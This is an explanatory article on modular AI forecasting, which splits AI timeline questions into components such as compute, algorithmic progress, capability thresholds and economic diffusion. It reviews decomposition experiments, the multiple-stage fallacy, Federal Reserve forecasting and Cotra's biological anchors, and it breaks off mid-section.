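# Modular AI forecasts: giving each component of the question to different specialists

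## What a modular AI forecast is

A modular AI forecast is a prediction about artificial intelligence made by splitting a large question into smaller ones, called components, answering each separately, and combining the answers by an explicit rule, which may be as simple as multiplication. Ideally, the people who know each component best would answer it, but in most existing modular forecasts one team answered them all. The alternative is a holistic forecast, in which someone considers the whole question and gives a date or a probability directly.

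### One question in four parts

Asked when AI could do most of the work that employers now pay people to do, a holistic forecaster might say 2040 and give reasons. A modular forecaster would start by forecasting compute (computing power). Researchers measure the compute used to train a model, that is, to produce it from data, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. How much compute developers will have depends on how quickly compute per dollar grows and how much companies spend. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year and spending about 2.5-fold. The people who know most about this are chip engineers and those who finance data centres and find electricity for them.

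Algorithms also improve, so the same performance takes less compute each year. Genewein and colleagues estimate this gain at about threefold a year. Making algorithms three times as efficient is roughly equivalent to having three times the hardware, so forecasters multiply physical compute by an efficiency factor to get effective compute. Machine learning researchers are well placed to estimate this factor, particularly those at large AI companies, because some of the techniques behind it are never published.

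The three rates multiply to 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten, so effective compute grows by about one order of magnitude a year. If that lasted a decade, effective compute would grow by ten orders of magnitude, or a factor of ten billion.

To produce a date, the forecast also needs a capability threshold, which is the defined level of AI ability whose arrival it dates, and an estimate of the effective compute needed to reach it. Suppose, for illustration, that doing most paid work takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute than developers have today. Dividing that gap by the yearly growth in orders of magnitude gives a wait of six years at the rounded rate, or 5.7 at the unrounded one. The specialists for this component build tests of AI ability and study how scores rise with compute. The estimate of six orders of magnitude is the least certain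 number in the calculation.

The calculation is easy to redo with other inputs. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year. Using 6 instead of 3 raises the yearly product to 22.5, and after ten years the two estimates of effective compute differ by a factor of about a thousand. But the gap of six orders of magnitude closes in 4.4 years instead of 5.7, so the date moves by little more than a year. Doubling the gap to twelve orders of magnitude would double the wait.

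The last component is economic. An AI that could do most paid work changes little until employers use it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when productivity and labour markets measurably shift. They note that sector-wide productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. AI may well spread faster, because companies can distribute software over the internet almost at once. Economists would estimate how much faster.

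Nobody is an expert in all four subjects. A chip engineer may know how many processors a factory will ship in 2028 but have no special insight into how quickly hospitals change their procedures. Sarma and colleagues write that "Computer scientists are ill-equipped to predict economic diffusion", and they want economists to join a field that computer scientists dominate. Specialists can also misunderstand each other without noticing. In one of their examples, a researcher predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most economically valuable work) by 2030, an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, and both turn out to be right because they were predicting different things. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* when they call predictions of AI's economic impact "joint forecasts"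 about what AI can do and how it spreads.

Forecasting is also a skill in itself, and most AI researchers have no record as forecasters, though they know AI. Superforecasters, whom researchers select for their measured record of accurate predictions, usually lack that subject knowledge. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for saying whether subject knowledge or forecasting skill matters more for questions about AGI.

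### What passes between the parts

An interface is the quantity or scenario that one component passes to the next. In the example above, it is effective compute, which the hardware and algorithm specialists estimate and the threshold specialist uses. A usable interface has a definition, a unit and a statement of uncertainty. "Tenfold a year" is not quite usable because it doesn't specify whether the growth applies to the largest single training run or to all the chips running AI anywhere. If the threshold specialist set the threshold for one of these, they cannot safely use a growth figure for the other.

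Thresholds need the same care. Many timeline forecasts predict when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. Some use a numerical threshold, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. An AI able to do most paid work might not have that effect.

Forecasters usually express uncertainty as a probability distribution, which spreads 100% of their belief over the possible answers. *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) includes several. Eli Lifland's overall distribution for one advanced-AI milestone reaches 10% by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085. If the specialist forecasting the next component received only the 50% date, they would not know that the 90% date is more than fifty years later, and would start with more confidence than Lifland had.

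Some interfaces are scenarios. An economist with no view on when AI will clear the threshold can still make a conditional forecast, an estimate of what would follow if it did. Basic probability is enough to combine this with an AI specialist's forecast of when that will happen, so neither has to take a position on the other's subject. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI specialists give a 50% chance of clearing the threshold by 2035. Economists give a 40% chance that AI does most paid work by 2045 if that happens, and a 2% chance if it does not. The combined forecast is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.21, or 21%.

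The 21% is an unconditional forecast, which Karger and colleagues explain as "all-things-considered". "Unconditional" describes what a forecast assumes, not how someone arrived at it. The 21% isn't holistic, because nobody reached it by thinking about the whole question.

### Who fills in the parts

Everything so far concerns structure. Who supplies the numbers is a separate matter, and there are four common arrangements:

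1. One author fills in every component. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report, which the research group Epoch AI later mapped in diagrams, is the best-known case.
2. One author or team builds the structure and borrows specialists' published data for the inputs. Epoch AI's own *GATE* (2025), a model that joins AI development to the wider economy, is an example.
3. Separate specialist panels each estimate one component, and analysts join the results. The clearest example comes from nuclear safety: NUREG-1150, a study of severe reactor accidents for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. One volume of Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks* records a panel that had six issues of its own.
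4. One mixed panel answers a chain of conditional questions, as in the 2026 survey by Karger and colleagues.

A modeller who borrows data from specialists still decides which study to trust and how far to extrapolate from it. GATE, for instance, derives population growth of about 0.5% a year from United Nations figures and then halves it, citing falling birth rates. That may be sensible, but no demographer made the decision. A mixed panel splits the question into components but doesn't assign them by expertise, so economists still estimate how fast AI will advance and AI engineers still estimate economic growth. Only separate panels restrict each component to its own specialists.

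Sarma and colleagues observe that single teams or individuals typically produce the influential AI forecasting models, and that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results. A good record for such a model would count in favour of splitting the question into components, but it would be weak evidence at best for giving those components to different specialists, because the model's makers did not work that way.

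### The case for dividing, and the case against

The open question is whether the division makes forecasts more accurate or mainly hides the ways in which the parts act on each other.

The simplest argument for a modular forecast is that it draws on expertise. *Expert opinion in risk analysis*, a conference paper on the NUREG-1150 method, defends the use of experts because some phenomena are too rare or too severe to settle by experiment, so the people who have studied them have the best available information. The same is true of much of AI forecasting, though the best available information may still be poor. Another argument is transparency. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that their overall view comes from weighing many considerations, and that a model lets them do this "transparently and explicitly" instead of in their heads.

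A modular forecast states its parts separately, so people who disagree about the final date can find the source of their disagreement. Two forecasters whose dates are twenty years apart may agree about chips and algorithms and differ only about how long employers will take to adopt AI. In that case they know which evidence to look for. Forecasters can also replace one part and keep the rest. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe an earlier model by Tom Davidson whose original forecast for AGI was 2040. Compute and algorithms then advanced faster than Davidson had assumed, and with the newer data the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Someone with a holistic forecast would have had to reconsider all of it, with no clear rule for how much to change the date.

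Against this, the components may not be separable. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithmic efficiency *A* grows according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ,

where *E* is the compute that developers spend on experiments and β and λ are positive. More experiments mean faster progress, and each further gain is harder to find than the last. Steady growth under this equation requires the growth rate of *A* to equal λ/β times the growth rate of *E*, so in the long run halving the growth of experimental compute halves the growth of algorithmic efficiency too.

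In the earlier example, suppose the growth of physical compute, measured in orders of magnitude a year, falls by half, and experimental compute slows with it. The hardware panel reports the slowdown, but the algorithms panel doesn't hear about it and still reports threefold gains a year. Combining their answers gives 7.9 years to close the gap of six orders of magnitude. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, closing the gap takes 11.4 years, so the combined forecast is three and a half years too early even though neither panel made a mistake within its own subject. Algorithmic progress would take time to slow, so the long-run relation overstates the immediate effect, but the combined forecast would still be too early.

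Specialists can define the quantity passed between their components differently, even when the components don't interact. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of algorithmic progress: a fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability, and a rise in capability for a fixed amount of compute. The first is measured as a multiple and the second in points on a capability scale (a median of about 0.4 a year on the paper's scale), so a modeller who asks a specialist for "the rate of algorithmic progress" could receive either. The wording of a threshold matters just as much. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A forecast that took its threshold from one of those questions and its economic effects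 from the other would contain a 69-year discrepancy, however carefully each component was done.

Modular forecasts can also seem more precise than they are. Multiplying a chain of estimates always produces a number, however weak the estimates, and their errors multiply too. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that only some of their parameters rest on empirical data and that the others are "intuitive guesses". When they improved their treatment of how AI speeds up AI research, their median date for fully automated coding moved three to five years later, a bigger change than all the new evidence of the preceding months had caused. Being able to replace one part of a model is useful, but it also means that a single modelling choice can outweigh a good deal of data. Epoch AI tells users in its documentation for GATE to treat the outputs as conditional forecasts, not as its own predictions, and warns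 that the model's numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns it produces.

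## Deciding whether to split the question

Splitting a question replaces one hard estimate with several that may be easier, but each new estimate has its own error. Whether splitting helps depends on how large those errors are. When the answer is a product of its components, simple arithmetic shows how large the errors can be before splitting stops helping.

### The break-even point

Forecasters calculate effective compute as a product of this kind, multiplying hardware, spending and algorithmic efficiency. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. On a base-10 log scale, an error of 1.0 means the estimate is off by a factor of ten, and an error of 0.5 means it is off by a factor of about three.

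Suppose the errors in the components are independent, so that being too high on one says nothing about the others. Their variances, which are the squares of their typical errors, then add up. Splitting beats a direct estimate with typical error σ_d when

σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ² < σ_d².

Suppose the direct error σ_d is 1.0, so that a direct forecast is typically wrong by a factor of ten. Three components with errors of 0.5 combine to √(3 × 0.25) = 0.87, or a factor of 7.4, which is a modest gain. Three components with errors of 0.7 combine to 1.21, or a factor of 16, so a direct forecast would have been better even though each component was easier than the whole. With *n* equally uncertain components, splitting helps only if each error is smaller than σ_d/√n, so the forecaster has to know each component more precisely as the number of components grows. The limit is 0.58 for three components and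 0.32, or about a factor of two, for ten.

*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) states the same requirements in words: the target should be hard to estimate, the parts should be easier, and the errors in the parts should not have a strong positive correlation. If two components are each 20% too high, multiplying them together gives an answer that is 44% too high. Components are rarely fully independent. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) prompts a language model to split a question into "independent (or semi-independent)" factual parts. For a company's possible bankruptcy, the prompt lists revenue and the broader market separately, although a weak market usually lowers revenue.

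The condition also leaves out bias, the part of an error that leans the same way every time. Adding it gives

(b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ)² + σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ² < b_d² + σ_d²,

where each *b* is a bias in log units. Splitting can therefore pay even when it makes the estimates more scattered, provided that direct guesses lean badly to one side. It can also fail with very precise components if all of them lean slightly in the same direction. Both cases occur in practice.

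### Experiments with quantities

MacGregor and Armstrong recruited 280 people through a university newspaper in Oregon and collected 1,078 estimates on ten problems. They randomly assigned people to estimate either a quantity directly or its parts, which the researchers then multiplied. They measured accuracy by the error ratio, the factor by which an estimate was too high or too low, so 1.0 is perfect.

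| Quantity | True value | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of the US, square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Athletic shoes made a year, pairs | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Men's trousers made a year, pairs | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| World wheat crop, bushels | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |
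| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |

Splitting helped with five of the six large quantities, although the gain for shoes and trousers was small enough to be chance. It made estimates worse for three of the four small quantities. The researchers had predicted roughly this pattern, expecting splitting to help when the answer was both extreme (here, seven or more digits) and uncertain, because people have little sense of such numbers and tend to guess too low.

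The car accident question shows how much of the gain can come from removing bias. Three quarters of the direct guesses were below about 1.5 million, while the true figure was 24.1 million. The split estimates were more scattered, with the middle half running from about 1.2 million to 63 million, but they were scattered around the true figure. On the wheat question, splitting also reduced the scatter, narrowing the gap between the upper and lower quartiles from 3.3 orders of magnitude to 0.9.

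Splitting the Argentine immigration question went wrong for the reason the break-even condition would suggest. People were about as uncertain of each part as of the whole, and multiplying the parts doubled the spread from one order of magnitude to two. The median participant missed one part, the population of the United States, by a factor of nearly two. Looking it up in an almanac would have fixed that but removed only a small part of a 47-fold error.

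MacGregor and Armstrong found the same pattern when they reanalysed two earlier studies. Splitting cut the typical error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0 in six problems with extreme and uncertain answers, but raised it from 1.8 to 2.3 in five easier problems from the same study. They suggest asking some 20 people for a direct estimate before splitting a question, and checking whether the upper quartile reaches seven digits. The next step is to compare the spread of the direct answers with the spread of the parts and of the recombined answer, and to leave the question whole if the direct answers are closer together.

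This rough rule comes from almanac questions, but it separates the parts of an AI forecast quite well. Effective compute ten years from now is a natural candidate for splitting, since few people have any intuition for growth by a factor of ten billion. A calendar year is a weaker candidate because its size is familiar. The capability threshold is also awkward, because estimating the effective compute needed to do most paid work may be no easier than estimating the date.

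Most studies of splitting questions about the future concern time series. In *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum (2005) looked at series subject to conflicting forces. The number of car accidents, for example, rises as people drive more and falls as cars become safer. They split 12 annual series into components whose forces didn't conflict and made 800 forecasts, up to ten years ahead. Nine of the series fully or partly met two conditions: subject knowledge suggested a sensible split, and the components were reasonably predictable. For these, splitting cut the median percentage error by more than half. It had little effect on the other three. Forecasters can check the second condition in advance by testing how well they would have predicted each component's past values.

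Tessier and Armstrong's *Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change* (2015) cites a review of 16 studies in which splitting always improved accuracy, by an average of 35% in the eight studies that measured the amount. This evidence is less decisive than it sounds because a study's average can hide individual questions on which splitting reduced accuracy, as the Oregon results show. Armstrong also wrote or co-wrote both the review and several studies in this literature.

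In Tessier and Armstrong's own test, on sales by American hotels and motels, error fell by an average of 37%. But both methods they compared added a forecast change to an estimate of current sales. The methods differed in that estimate, which one took from a preliminary government survey and the other improved by averaging the survey with an economic model. So the test measures the benefit of improving one component. That is encouraging for anyone thinking of hiring specialists, but it isn't evidence that a split forecast is more accurate than an unsplit one.

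A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, takes a more sceptical view. It relies on a 2006 survey by Lawrence and colleagues, who found surprisingly little research from the preceding 25 years and only a few studies with a control group that forecast the whole directly. Those few studies favoured splitting. In one, people forecast better when they estimated trend, seasonal pattern and random variation separately, and in another, when they judged the effect of each special event on its own. Lawrence and colleagues also repeat a warning from Goodwin and Wright that splitting can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when people tire from answering so many questions.

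The post's main objection is that all this has little to do with multiplying the probabilities of yes-or-no events, as many AI forecasts do. That seems right, because a forecaster can learn a seasonal pattern that repeats every year, but nobody has seen the steps towards AGI happen before. After a reader pointed out that the evidence against splitting was just as weak, the author agreed to change the post's title.

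### Experiments with probabilities

For probabilities, the result of splitting depends a good deal on the rule that combines the parts. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) tested the rule behind the 21% example above, which averages two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely the conditioning event is. In two experiments, graduate business students gave direct and conditioned probabilities for 32 general knowledge questions. The conditioned probabilities were more accurate, and more consistent when the students took the questionnaire again.

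The explanation given there is that averaging cancels some random error and moderates overly extreme answers. Suppose the conditioning event has a 50% chance, the two conditional probabilities are 60% and 30%, and each of the three estimates has an independent error of ten percentage points. The combined error is about eight points, so splitting helps even though no part is easier to judge than a direct answer. Multiplying probabilities together does not have this averaging effect. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives a general expression for this random error from the properties of the component assessments, so an analyst can compare a proposed split with a direct estimate in advance.

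Other researchers have asked for whole probability distributions. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, Hora, Dodd and Hora (1993) found that splitting improved accuracy for three quantities with at least eight digits, such as the sales of a drugstore chain in Hawaii, which fits the Oregon pattern. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) told participants the population of the United States rather than having them guess it, and those participants rated the components as easier than the whole. The Oregon participants who had to estimate parts were less confident than those who answered directly. This was probably an improvement, because people answering directly expected 38.9% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, and only 10.9% did. Those who estimated parts were still badly overconfident, expecting 32.6% and achieving 9.0%.

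Language models make larger tests possible because researchers can put hundreds of questions to the same forecaster. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, took 500 questions about events in late 2025 and had an AI agent write three to five subquestions for each. GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions. Gemini 3 Pro then answered the main question, with or without that material. The researchers scored the answers with the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

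The subquestions improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132. When the researchers resampled their questions, the version with subquestions scored better 94.4% of the time, which is suggestive but a little short of the usual 95% standard. The improvement came from better calibration. For example, events given a 70% chance happened closer to 70% of the time. The forecasts became slightly worse at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

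It is hard to say how much of this the splitting caused, because the version with subquestions also had more research behind it, most of it done two days later. Gemini also used the subforecasts only as background for its own forecast, with no explicit rule for combining them, so the result was closer to a holistic forecast with extra background than to a modular one.

*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of extra research by giving both methods the same evidence. Its system has a language model assess the evidence piece by piece and then aggregates the assessments, instead of asking for one judgement on everything. The system did better on most measures of accuracy and calibration, and stayed ahead after controlling for computation. However, it splits up the evidence rather than the question. Simply telling a model to split the problem seems to do little. *Prompt Engineering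 Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested prompts that included an instruction to break intractable problems into tractable ones, and found that changing the prompt is unlikely to matter much.

### Long chains of conditions

Many AI forecasts list events that must all happen and multiply their probabilities:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The formula is exact, but critics doubt that people can supply the right numbers for it, and think the mistakes mostly push the answer down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, named this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, and so about a 2% chance of passing all six. Once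 Trump had passed four, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, while prediction markets put that chance at 74%.

Yudkowsky thinks people fail to condition properly on earlier stages. If Trump has won the first four, he is a stronger candidate than Silver thought, and the later stages should look easier. Even forecasters who know this find it hard to change their minds enough about a success they are only imagining. People also overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they avoid probabilities close to 100%. Avoiding high probabilities can cause a large error in a long chain. If ten steps each have a true probability of 95%, all ten succeed 60% of the time. A cautious forecaster who says 85% for each gets 20%, about a third of the true figure, even though no single answer looks unreasonable. The simple break-even condition doesn't account for small biases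 like these that all point in the same direction.

The best-known AI forecast of this type is Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They define transformative AGI as AI that can do almost every valuable task for no more than a person would cost, which they put at under $25 an hour. They then list ten requirements and give each a probability that assumes the earlier ones have been met.

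| Requirement by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Massive growth in chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.7% |
| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% | 0.7% |
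| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.5% |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | 0.4% |
| No derailment by depression | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to meet this objection by conditioning each step on the ones before it, and they say some of their numbers would otherwise have been much lower. They also tried to define the steps broadly enough to cover alternative routes.

A commenter on the forum version, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, still found the argument "unnecessarily conjunctive", because unusually good progress in one area can make up for poor progress in another. The commenter compared the method to requiring each of five normally distributed numbers to be above its own average, a 1 in 32 chance, when the question is only whether their sum will be above its average, a 1 in 2 chance.

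The same thing can happen with effective compute. Suppose that AI needs six more orders of magnitude, and that hardware and algorithms each have an even and independent chance of supplying at least three. A forecaster who sets a separate pass-or-fail test of three for each gets a probability of 25%. But that leaves out combinations such as two from hardware and four from algorithms, which also total six. If both distributions are symmetrical around three, the chance that the total reaches six is 50%.

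The paper's defender replied that the analogy fails because the paper multiplies conditional probabilities. The commenter withdrew part of the criticism after noticing that the paper does allow for algorithms much more efficient than the brain. But conditioning answers only part of the objection, because the product is still the probability that all ten requirements are met. If AI could transform the economy without one of them, the true probability is higher. The defender also conceded that the learning-speed step is "heavily entangled" with timing. The later the algorithms arrive, the less time remains for training, but the paper uses a single 40% for all those cases.

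Others defend the method itself. Yudkowsky had singled out an estimate by Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, answers that the probabilities were already conditional and that thinking through the steps guards against excessive optimism. Kaufman admits that the catch-all "other" categories in an early version, since corrected, added up to a 75% chance of failure by themselves. Kaufman also notes that businesses successfully estimate what share of people will complete a purchase by multiplying the rates for each stage. But these businesses can measure each stage, which an AI forecaster usually can't do.

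Commenters on Yudkowsky's post complained that the word "fallacy" lets people dismiss any staged argument without finding a mistake in it. According to one quoted recollection, the top forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a large forecasting tournament, used staged estimates all the time.

People still make this argument. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes it against a blogger who multiplied the probabilities of five stages to reach a 2.6% risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI. The blogger had conditioned each stage on the earlier ones, and replied that people can also err by ignoring how many claims an argument depends on. Harms offers a counterexample in which someone splits humanity's survival into 100 separate years and gives each a cautious 99%. The chance of surviving them all is then only 37%, which makes catastrophe look likely.

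The direction of the error thus depends on which outcome the forecaster breaks up. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the reverse mistake, in which a long list of possible routes to an event makes it seem too probable. A sensible check is to split the question both ways, into what success requires and into the ways it could fail, and see whether the resulting probabilities of success and failure add up to 100%.

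There is still no proper test of splitting on yes-or-no forecasts. The sceptical forum post suggests a quick one, in which four forecasters spend 20 minutes on each question and choose at random whether to split it. Together they could finish 70 forecasts in under six hours.

### A forecast that specialists do divide

In most of the experiments above, one person answered every part. MacGregor and Armstrong mention using different experts for different parts, but only as a possibility. The best example of specialists working on a regular forecast is the US Federal Reserve, whose staff prepare an economic forecast before each of the eight yearly meetings at which officials set interest rates.

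Laurence Meyer, then a governor of the Fed, described how it uses models in a 1997 speech, *The Role for Structural Macroeconomic Models*. In his account, a team of specialists covers the sectors of the economy. They consult statistical models of their sectors but can depart from their results. Everyone uses the same assumptions about interest rates, government budgets, oil prices and foreign economic policies. They start from a figure for income and revise their forecasts repeatedly until the sector forecasts add up to the forecast for total output.

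The revision is necessary because the parts depend on the total. Consumers spend more when incomes rise, and incomes rise when the economy produces more. In an invented example, the specialists start by assuming 3% growth in income, but their sector forecasts add up to only 2.3% growth in output. They therefore lower the assumption, which lowers spending and reduces the sum again. If each percentage point of income growth adds 0.6 points to the sum, the two figures are equal at 1.25%. If the team had published the first sum, its forecast would have been more than a point too high, even though every specialist was right given the 3% assumption.

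Bloomberg's *Meet the Woman Leading the Fed's Crucial Economic Forecasting Team* reports that the Fed division responsible for the forecasts has a staff of 357. The forecasts appear in a document called the Tealbook (the Greenbook until 2010) and become public after five years, so outsiders can check them.

Romer and Romer (2000) found the Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts substantially more accurate than private ones. Faust and Wright (2009), using a large dataset as it stood at the time of each forecast, also found the staff's forecasts close to the best available, though their advantage on inflation was smaller and less consistent. Hoesch, Rossi and Sekhposyan later found that the advantage had weakened.

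Chudik and Martínez García, in *Fed's forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises*, compared 318 Fed staff forecasts of consumer price inflation, made from 1980 to 2019, with the Blue Chip consensus, an average of private forecasts. The mean squared error was 1.63 for the staff and 1.58 for Blue Chip, so both were typically wrong by about 1.3 percentage points. The staff did better in the earlier years and mostly worse from the early 2000s. They were also more willing to depart from recent experience, which did not always make their forecasts more accurate. Averaging the two forecasts reduced the mean squared error to 1.54.

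Some evidence also suggests that the staff could have used their information better. Chang and Levinson (2020), in *Raiders of the Lost High-Frequency Forecasts*, studied roughly weekly staff forecasts and found that errors in the GDP forecasts correlated with the staff's own revisions. If a forecast is efficient, its latest revision does not help predict its remaining error.

So specialists can produce a coherent forecast on schedule for decades, and it is about as accurate as a good private consensus. But this comparison doesn't show whether dividing the work helped. The staff had more people and, as Romer and Romer argue, a broader set of information, and either could account for the early lead. Blue Chip benefits from averaging many forecasts, which cancels some of their errors. The staff also forecast under an assumption about monetary policy, as the Philadelphia Fed's *Tealbook (formerly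 Greenbook) Data Sets* explains, and a wrong assumption can make a forecast inaccurate even if its components were otherwise sound.

Private forecasters also divide the problem, so they aren't a clean example of the holistic approach. Before joining the Fed, Meyer ran a forecasting firm that used a large structural model of the economy, which is a way of working through components. One of the two groups being compared also has a much larger staff. A fair test would give the same specialists the same data and ask half of them, chosen at random, to forecast total output directly before anyone had seen the sector forecasts.

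## Splitting a timeline forecast into components

No well-known AI timeline forecast has had a team of sector specialists like the Federal Reserve's. The landmark forecast of the early 2020s was *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when AI might have at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution, and her median was about 2050. That estimate is now outdated. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander puts current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The way Cotra divided the question is still useful because it shows what a component must be like before a specialist can be given it.

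### The four inputs

Cotra narrowed the question to when some AI project could afford the compute to train a single transformative model. The main input is the compute requirement, the number of FLOP needed to train such a model with 2020 algorithms. Fixing the algorithms at one date lets a separate input cover later algorithmic progress.

Cotra estimated that separate input, algorithmic progress, mainly from a study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image-recognition models published between 2012 and 2019. The newest needed 44 times less compute than the oldest to reach the same performance, so the compute needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this halving time to two to three years, reasoning that researchers could aim directly at an image benchmark but not yet at a transformative task.

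She assumed compute prices would halve every 2.5 years. This was a compromise between the older trend of one to two years, known as Moore's law, and the three to four years seen between 2008 and 2018. Epoch AI notes that she also expected the improvement to level off after six orders of magnitude.

The last input is willingness to spend. DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, AlphaStar, had cost about $1 million to train. Cotra expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, with the cost then doubling every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. That limit was suggested by past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project, which took about 0.5% of American GDP at its height, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022).

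### From a gap to a date

A quantity that doubles every 2.5 years grows 1.32-fold a year, and one that doubles every two years grows 1.41-fold. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, the middle of Cotra's range, effective compute grows by 1.32 × 1.32 × 1.41, or about 2.5-fold a year. The date then comes from the same division as in the opening example:

years to threshold = orders of magnitude still to cross ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year.

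In symbols, where *C* is effective compute and *g* is its yearly growth factor,

T = log₁₀(C_needed ÷ C_now) ÷ log₁₀(g).

GPT-3, the most advanced language model in 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. If a transformative model needs 10³⁵, the gap is 12 orders of magnitude. If training compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it gains log₁₀(2.5), or about 0.4, orders of magnitude annually. Closing the gap would then take 12 ÷ 0.4 = 30 years, which gives 2050.

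If the requirement, and therefore the gap, is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by 2.5 years, whereas an error in the growth rate affects every year of the wait. For example, if algorithmic efficiency doubled every year, effective compute would gain 0.57 orders of magnitude annually and the wait would fall to 21 years.

In Cotra's own model, the growth rate varies. Because spending rises to $1 billion by 2025, effective compute is already about four orders of magnitude above GPT-3's level that year. It then grows about 2.5-fold a year until the early 2040s, when spending reaches the 1% limit and can grow only as fast as the economy (3% a year in her spreadsheet). Under these assumptions, a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP is met in about 2046, so the simple formula is off by roughly four years, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the requirement itself.

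### Six anchors for one number

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra had no trend from which to estimate how much compute one would require. She took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing a brain. She counted this in six ways, which she called anchors.

Three of them are neural network anchors, which apply the training methods of 2020 to a model of roughly brain-like power. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, had estimated that the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Cotra took about 10¹⁵ as her central figure and added an order of magnitude in case AI makes poorer use of its computation. She then multiplied three quantities:

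training FLOP = F × H × N.

*F* is the compute a model uses per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. *H* is the effective horizon, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. *N* is the number of episodes of that length in training, and it scales with the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) raised to a power of about 0.8.

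With *F* at 10¹⁶ and a horizon of 32 seconds, about 3 × 10¹³ episodes require 10³¹ FLOP. Longer horizons require far more compute, and Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Answering customer service calls probably has a short horizon, because the right reply usually depends on what the caller has just said. Learning to acquire a complex new skill over months might have a long one. But a long task doesn't always need a long horizon. OpenAI's program for the computer game Dota played games of about 20 minutes with a horizon of only two minutes, because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

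The lifetime anchor instead counts the computation in a brain from birth to age 32, about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this by three orders of magnitude, since machines need many more examples than people do. She also cut off the lowest values, arguing that if AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP had been enough, some company would already have built a transformative model or at least made a great deal of money. The cutoff removed about 30% of the anchor's probability and raised its median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

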